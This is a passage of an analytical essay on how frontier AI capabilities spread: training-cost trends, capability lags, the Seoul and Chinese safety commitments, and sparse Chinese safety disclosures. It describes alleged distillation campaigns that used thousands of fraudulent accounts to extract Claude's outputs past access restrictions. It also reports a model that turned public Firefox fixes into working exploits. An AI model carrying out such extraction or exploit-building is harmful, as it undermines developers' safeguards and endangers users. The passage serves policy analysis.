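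DeepSeek was also lucky in its timing. Patel and colleagues argue that this kind of training was so new that small amounts of compute still brought large gains. They point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, but it got far less attention. They expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leaders had scaled the method up.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper?

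V3 belongs to a longer trend. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They give two reasons. Chips do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. If i is the money spent, f_h the number of operations it buys and f_a the performance that a developer can get from those operations, then performance is

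p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. This produces what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. It also produces a performance effect, in which a given sum buys better performance, and this benefits the developers with the most money too.

If a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost $33 million after one year and about $11 million after two. The result depends heavily on the rate, and estimates of the rate differ widely. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, Patel and colleagues give fourfold a year as the usual estimate, and report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks tenfold is possible.

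| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $40 million | $16 million | $6.4 million | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 2.7 years |
| 4-fold | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million | $0.1 million | 1.3 years |

The estimates from Patel and colleagues and from image recognition cover only improvements in algorithms. Chip performance per dollar has also doubled about every two years, which would cut the cost by a further factor of 1.4 a year.

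V3 fits this trend fairly well. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed fell slightly less than threefold a year. The true gain was larger, because V3 matched GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in DeepSeek's tests. Even so, anyone who had followed these estimates could have expected some company to train such a model for a few million dollars around then, but it was surprising that the company was Chinese and had not signed the Seoul commitments.

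Cheaper training does not by itself remove the leaders' advantage, because leaders also get more from each dollar, which is called the performance effect. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $100 million. If efficiency triples in a year, the follower can do what would have taken $300 million the year before, and the leader can do what would have taken $3 billion. At that rate, the follower needs a little over two years to reach the leader's original level, and by then the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much training as it did at the start. Leaders have also raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

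In this model, dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the companies that spend most and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that society should use that time to build defences. This claim is weaker than the few-developers assumption and is consistent with V3 and R1. The time available depends on the capability lag, which is how long a follower takes to match what a leader has already done.

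But a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous even if the leading developers have a better one. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they expect this to be much harder in biology. Some dangerous tools may also never have needed a large budget. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. An agreement among a few frontier developers would never have covered specialised systems of this size.

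Their basic model assumes that every developer benefits equally from new methods, but in 2023 they thought leaders were pulling ahead because companies such as OpenAI had stopped publishing how they trained their models. DeepSeek published its methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost at once. Publication therefore helped small developers enter and large ones stay ahead, and it reduced the leaders' control over how fast their methods spread.

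### Learning from a rival's model

Another route to the frontier is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts or write new problems for reinforcement learning. Much distillation is routine. DeepSeek, for example, used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning and trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples assembled using R1.

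Distillation causes disputes when the strong model belongs to a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic accused the companies of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post alleges only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

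| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The accusation may be true, but outsiders cannot check the attribution because the post describes this evidence without reproducing it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

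DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Patel and colleagues also thought so. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, though it acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and would have included some AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that reinforcement learning was probably enough. DeepSeek's reply was about OpenAI's models and came before Anthropic's accusation, so it does not settle what DeepSeek did with Claude. In July 2026, a White House official repeated the charge against Moonshot and added that the company had trained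 its new model, Kimi K3, on Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to have. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* reported that Moonshot had not responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. Its figures support this much better for Moonshot and MiniMax than for DeepSeek. The 150,000 exchanges alleged for DeepSeek are less than 1 percent of the total and under a fifth of the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its own small models. Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so the post does not show that Claude contributed to V3 or R1. The quantities alleged for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to make a real difference to a model's programming skills, but the number of exchanges alone does not show how much worse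 their models would have been without them.

If some entrants depend on the leaders, they may find it easier to come close to the frontier than to pass it. Leaders can lengthen the lag by detecting copying sooner or delaying the sale of access to their best models. Pilz and colleagues had treated paid access as a safer way to share a model than publishing its weights, because the developer can refuse dangerous requests. Distillation weakens that distinction, since a customer may copy part of the model's capability through thousands of harmless-looking requests. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic expects. This is plausible for a model trained only on Claude's programming answers, which would contain few examples of Claude refusing to help.

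The Seoul commitments do not address this. Signatories agreed to protect unreleased weights, but a rival can learn from a model's answers without obtaining its weights. MiniMax, like Anthropic, had signed the commitments by February 2025. If Anthropic's account is correct, MiniMax ran the largest of the three campaigns without violating them.

### What remains expensive

Frontier development is still expensive, even though training runs have become cheaper. A laboratory still needs chips for failed experiments. Patel and colleagues estimate that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way of compressing the model's working memory of a conversation, took a team several months to develop. The technique cut that memory by about 93 percent, so each chip could serve more users. But every answer still costs money, and reasoning models cost more to run because they write hundreds or thousands of tokens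 before they reply. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at cost to win customers. A developer that releases open weights can leave some of this expense to whoever runs the model, but it also gives up some of the income.

The Chinese developers have raised money on a scale that reflects these costs. At the end of 2025, Moonshot raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. It planned to spend the money on computing capacity and K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. In July 2026, after K3 came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. In June, before K3 came out, its subscriptions and other regular sales were running at about $300 million a year, and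 one of those sources said that daily sales had since risen at least sixfold. In August, Moonshot reportedly opened another round at a valuation of $50 billion as it prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Dina's *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (2026) noted that investors were paying these prices even though open-weight AI was losing money.

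DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money until 2026. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* put its first outside funding at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* later put its latest round at about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) and reported that the company was spending more heavily on data centres. The latest round is about 2,700 times the published cost of training V3, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised far more, over $100 billion.

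Sums like these limit how many companies can stay near the frontier, and they make those companies easy for a government to identify. But the outsiders who provide the money do not necessarily get a say in how a company behaves. According to The Decoder, most investors in DeepSeek's first outside round had to accept no voting rights and agree not to sell their shares for five years. The exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which kept its vote, so the Chinese state was the only new investor that could use its shares to press DeepSeek on safety.

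## How many developers are at or near the frontier?

By mid-2025 at least twelve companies had trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, but DeepSeek was not one of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had searched for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek's V3 used only about a third of that. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was above that threshold. The number of frontier developers therefore depends on whether one measures training compute or capability, and on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count.

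### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Seven American companies trained 26 of them: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu trained four, France's Mistral two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco one. All of these developers except ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. If compute is the only measure, the Seoul organisers had reached most of the right companies.

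The list is inexact because many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it for some models from their test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and one of Alibaba's models was wrongly placed above the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold but may have been above it.

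The list is also getting harder to update. Alibaba probably joined it in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for that model is speculative, and it has no estimate for most of the leading models of late 2025. A lower threshold would add many more developers. Of the "large-scale" models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, 45 come from the European Union and 41 from the UK. Any fixed threshold will eventually cover many models, as Epoch AI has forecast.

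### Counting by capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below come from a single edition of the index, from around the end of 2025.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
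| Google | United States | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 4.1 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 | 8.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 8.9 |
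| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 9.4 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | 19.1 |

Three developers, all American, were within five points of the top. At least seven were within ten, three of them Chinese. When the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to doubling the length of task a model could complete, as METR measures it. If that still held, a model ten points behind could handle tasks about a quarter as long.

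These scores also show that compute and capability are only loosely connected. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than a hundred times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, but Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used more than ten times as much compute.

The Seoul commitments do not specify how closely a model has to match the most advanced ones. On the strictest reading, only the leader counts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's looser definition would probably include all seven developers within ten points.

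By November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The index's method changed that month, so newer scores are not comparable with those in the table. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on different tests, had also revised its index. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

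A month earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, whereas K3.1 Pro was 28 percent below Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Such percentages depend heavily on the test. Two models that score 95 and 98 on an easy test are 3 percent apart, however much they differ on harder work. Percentage gaps on the ECI are meaningless because its scale is arbitrary and could just as well have given GPT-5 a score of 50.

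### How far behind are the followers?

The capability lag is easier to interpret because it is measured in months. Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the lag at six and a half months.

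The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for one dangerous skill, attacking computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

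AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than the other model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best available when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

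Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2) and a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
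| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The rows in this table compare different groups of models on different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening. The true lag may also be longer than most of them suggest. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, also used private tests and found that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. If so, the four-month lag measured in May 2026 would be closer to eight months.

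The number also depends on how developers are counted, as the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. When it came out in July 2026, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

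One common method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower and count the time since its release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the same index. By this measure K3 is weeks behind, because the only models above it were so new, but the result would be the same if those models had been twice as good. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that counting from the next stronger model understates the lag, while counting from the next weaker one overstates it. He prefers to fit a smooth trend to each group and measure the gap between them, though this can hide a sudden advance, which K3 may have been.

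Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while Americans kept describing China as catching up. Both views can be right if Chinese developers keep reaching levels that recently seemed alarming.

### A moving frontier and a fixed level of danger

A few companies can hold the lead indefinitely while the number of developers whose models can do something dangerous keeps growing. Suppose that in January one developer's model becomes able to break into a typical company network unaided. Nine other developers reach the same point later, the first after four months, the next after five, and so on up to twelve. All ten keep improving at the same rate.

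| Month | Developers past the leader's January level | Developers within six months of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 4 |
| May | 2 | 4 |
| July | 4 | 4 |
| October | 7 | 4 |
| Next January | 10 | 4 |

Over the year, the number of developers past the January level rises from one to ten, and this is the count that matters for network break-ins. The number near the frontier stays at four, so someone who counted only those developers would conclude that the field hadn't grown. If every lag were twice as long, only four developers would be past the January level after a year, but all ten would be after two. Longer lags give everyone else more time to prepare, but they don't reduce the number of developers that eventually pass that level.

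The few-developers assumption is about how many developers are past the danger level, so the middle column is the relevant one. An agreement among the four companies near the frontier covers all of these developers until July, but fewer than half of them by the following January.

The example assumes that dangerous skills spread at the same pace as general ability, which may be wrong for a particular skill. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability yet, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In December 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equal to Mythos "within months", so the lag behind Mythos was already about eight months, longer than average. Followers may also run out of money or chips before they catch up.

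The level of danger can also change over time. A model that was dangerous in January may be fairly harmless a year later if defenders have used the lag, which AISI calls preparation time, to repair weaknesses. But they have to be quick. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the leaders at the time.

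Weaker models can also partly make up for being weaker by being cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so about seventy attempts with V4-Pro would cost as much as one with Opus. The extra attempts help if failures are partly due to luck, but not if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires.

### Forecasts of a crowded frontier

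Some researchers expect the leaders' advantage itself to shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the finding that each increase in compute helps less than the one before. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If C is the compute used in training, the loss of a well-designed model is

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

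No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because some text is unpredictable. Each doubling of compute cuts the rest by about a tenth.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both begin with $1,000. One raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, as the largest developers have done, and the "meek" one spends $1,000 for ever. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With their numbers, the leader's advantage after t years is

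0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The leader's advantage over the meek developer peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer.

The same equations also imply that the lag in months keeps growing. A $1,000 budget is enough to match the leader's year-three level just before year six. In year ten, the meek developer has only reached the leader's year-five level, so it is almost five years behind. The two models are still hard to tell apart, because the leader's last five years of spending improved its model so little.

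Real followers such as DeepSeek spend far more than $1,000 and raise their budgets every year, so the spending assumption makes the forecast cautious. It is much less clear that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues assume that every model learns to predict the same body of human text. They are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, as R1 and many later models partly were. Small differences also add up over long tasks. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a hundred-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets 98 percent right does so 13 percent of the time. They also mention contests as an exception, since a slightly better player can win nearly every game, and this applies to attacks on a defended network.

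The paper's data support only half of the forecast. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the gap to the best model on a test of general knowledge closed quickly. In a comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew. These results are better evidence that strong models become cheap to use than that small developers can build them.

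*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how more developers might reach the frontier because the leaders stop advancing. Leading models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and by one estimate the world has around 300 trillion tokens of usable text. If bigger training runs stopped improving models, the largest companies would need fewer of the chips they now buy up, and newcomers could get them more cheaply. Researchers would leave to start their own laboratories. More and more companies would reach the same limit, which Caputo calls the pretraining frontier, and regulators used to watching a few companies would struggle to keep up.

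Caputo offered this as one possibility and thought any ceiling would be temporary. There is little sign of one so far. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, and in 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about eight points above GPT-5.

### The case for a concentrated frontier

Leaders can also keep their advantage by finding new ways to turn compute into capability. Caputo's examples are letting models reason for longer, generating synthetic training data and automating research. All three favour companies that already have the most chips.

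The leading American developers have far more money and computing power than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. The $15 billion that DeepSeek reportedly raised in its latest round would cover about four and a half months of spending at that quarterly rate. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

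But these resources have produced a surprisingly short lead. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. The measured lag is closer to six months. National totals are a crude guide to a developer's compute, since many companies share the capacity and much of it serves customers. Still, Chinese developers have evidently found ways to make up part of the difference. 80,000 Hours argues that they could not do so without American help, including American chips. If restrictions on chips and distillation cut off that help, the lag could grow to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed. That would delay the follower in the example above from July to October.

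Even if only a few companies lead, the group behind them can also change. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. "Dozens" overstates how many are near the frontier, since only three Chinese developers were within ten points on the ECI at the end of 2025. But different companies have stood out at different times. DeepSeek drew the attention in January 2025, Zhipu had the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026, and Moonshot came closest to the American leaders in July 2026. An agreement with the best Chinese developer might therefore not cover the company that leads China a year later.

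Automated research could help the leaders more than money or chips, because a company with the best models could use them to build better ones faster. Suppose a follower is six months behind in January, and AI tools then double the leader's rate of progress without helping the follower. A year later the leader is ahead by eighteen months' worth of progress at the old rate. But the follower still reached the leader's January level in July, as it would have if the leader hadn't sped up. A wider lead therefore doesn't keep a dangerous capability with the leaders unless something stops the followers from advancing.

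## What have Chinese developers promised, and what have they done?

Zhipu AI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and missed the deadline. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, from the China and AI newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), cites an online tracker that found no evidence of progress from Zhipu in any of five areas. Yet before it listed its shares in January 2026, the company, now called Z.ai, told investors that it had been the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul.

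MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the Paris summit, as MLex noted, so nobody could have expected either company to have a framework ready. But neither seems to have published one since. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers commentary from the second half of 2025, states that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post written after DeepSeek released V3.2, says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. At least five signatories from other countries also had no published framework in December 2025.

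In January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign in Paris. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent never did, but all three had already signed a Chinese text.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, 17 Chinese companies agreed to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance (AIIA) is an industry body that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business and the three Chinese companies now on the Seoul list. Moonshot was not in this first group. By May 2026 more than 20 companies had signed, according to Inferential Gap.

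The Chinese commitments covered most of the companies that the Seoul organisers had missed. Both the Chinese and Seoul commitments include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Organisational structures for safety | A named leader and a specialised safety team |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Red-teaming before each release or update |
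| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no promise to explain them |
| Response at the limit | No development or deployment unless the company can reduce the risk | No equivalent |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Information on safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of data and infrastructure |
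| Open weights | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Social risks | Bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result. Suppose red-teaming shows that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the company cannot find a way to prevent it. A Seoul signatory has promised not to release the model if the risk is above the company's own threshold. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to run the test, have someone in charge of safety and tell the public about potential risks, but it could still release the model without breaking those promises.

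The Chinese signatories also have different priorities for testing large models, emphasizing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Such tests would detect bad medical advice, but a model that gives excellent advice on weapons might still pass.

The Chinese promises go further in other respects. Signatories agree to watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data, and to run regular mock attacks on their own infrastructure. The promises also include a clause on open-source projects, though its use of the word "appropriate" leaves each company to decide what the clause requires.

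Singer found some of the wording identical and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. If so, the Chinese drafters probably left out the thresholds on purpose. He suggests that including them could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to use AI to boost the economy and was still trying to repair its reputation after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

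He also argues that the Chinese text matters more than its wording suggests because of who backed it. It was announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations that later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as a preview of the law. But *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, pointed out that the commitments came with no timetable.

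### Was there a second round?

CAICT presented an expanded version of the commitments, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to the Chinese news site Secrss, the additions covered international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. CAICT, which runs the AIIA's secretariat, said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing.

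AI Frontiers described this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". That would have been a bad sign, because DeepSeek was by then China's best-known developer. A reader objected that the supposed second round was only a plan for future work that no company could yet be expected to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and other companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

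The Secrss account fits the objection fairly well. The organisations it names as presenting the framework were research bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it also mentions signatory companies without listing them, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had declined anything. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had backed away from its promises.

The companies' July 2025 disclosures matter more, and accounts of them also differ. In May 2026 Inferential Gap wrote that the signatories had not publicly detailed how they were meeting the commitments. The companies could have made disclosures and still not have provided that detail, if they described their policies and teams in general terms. Outsiders learn much less from a company's statement that it tests its models than from the test results.

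### How many test results have they published?

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that estimated DeepSeek's hardware costs, counted published results for 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The Indian Express reported the main figures.

| Published safety results | Releases | Share |
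|---|---|---|
| Specific to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Specific to the model and available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably had some disclosure that did not meet the definition. A disclosure counted only if the company published a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

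The definition also lowers the percentage. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, it scores 10 percent. Companies also name versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages. The total includes 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products.

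The 3.6 percent figure also doesn't measure compliance with the Chinese commitments, because the count begins almost four years before anyone signed them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major releases, but counting every small or experimental model would probably lower their percentages too.

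The same review also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding concerns only the strongest models and the dangers the Seoul commitments were made to address, so the number of minor versions does not affect it. In May 2026, a smaller check by Inferential Gap similarly found no safety results in the latest technical documents from eight leading Chinese developers.

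### Why keep the results private?

DeepSeek reportedly evaluated the frontier risks of its models in 2025 but did not publish the results, the scope or the date. Chang and Hsiao describe the evaluation in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, citing a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources. According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a general document on its training methods that it evaluates safety, runs mock attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Neither the unpublished evaluation nor the general document lets readers judge the safety of a particular model.

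Sarah Sun, who heads an AI governance non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that the incentives differ between the two countries. American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money. A Chinese company that draws attention to its own model's risks may have trouble with regulators and investors.

Some Chinese developers probably also test less. The newsletter Inferential Gap gives several reasons. Many Chinese researchers consider catastrophic scenarios far-fetched, or trust the government to step in if models become dangerous, though the newsletter bases this on a few conversations. Employees and campaigners put less pressure on Chinese companies than on American ones. Companies trying to catch up with few chips also have a strong reason to use them for capability, since safety can take a lot of computing power. For some OpenAI launches, a system that applies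 the company's safety rules has used as much as 16 percent of total computing power.

If Chinese companies test their models but fear publicity, a confidential arrangement with a regulator or a foreign institute could work, but if they don't test, they have no results to share. Outsiders can't tell from the published record which is true, and that is a serious weakness for a norm that relies on companies noticing whether others keep their promises.

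### Z.ai's staged release

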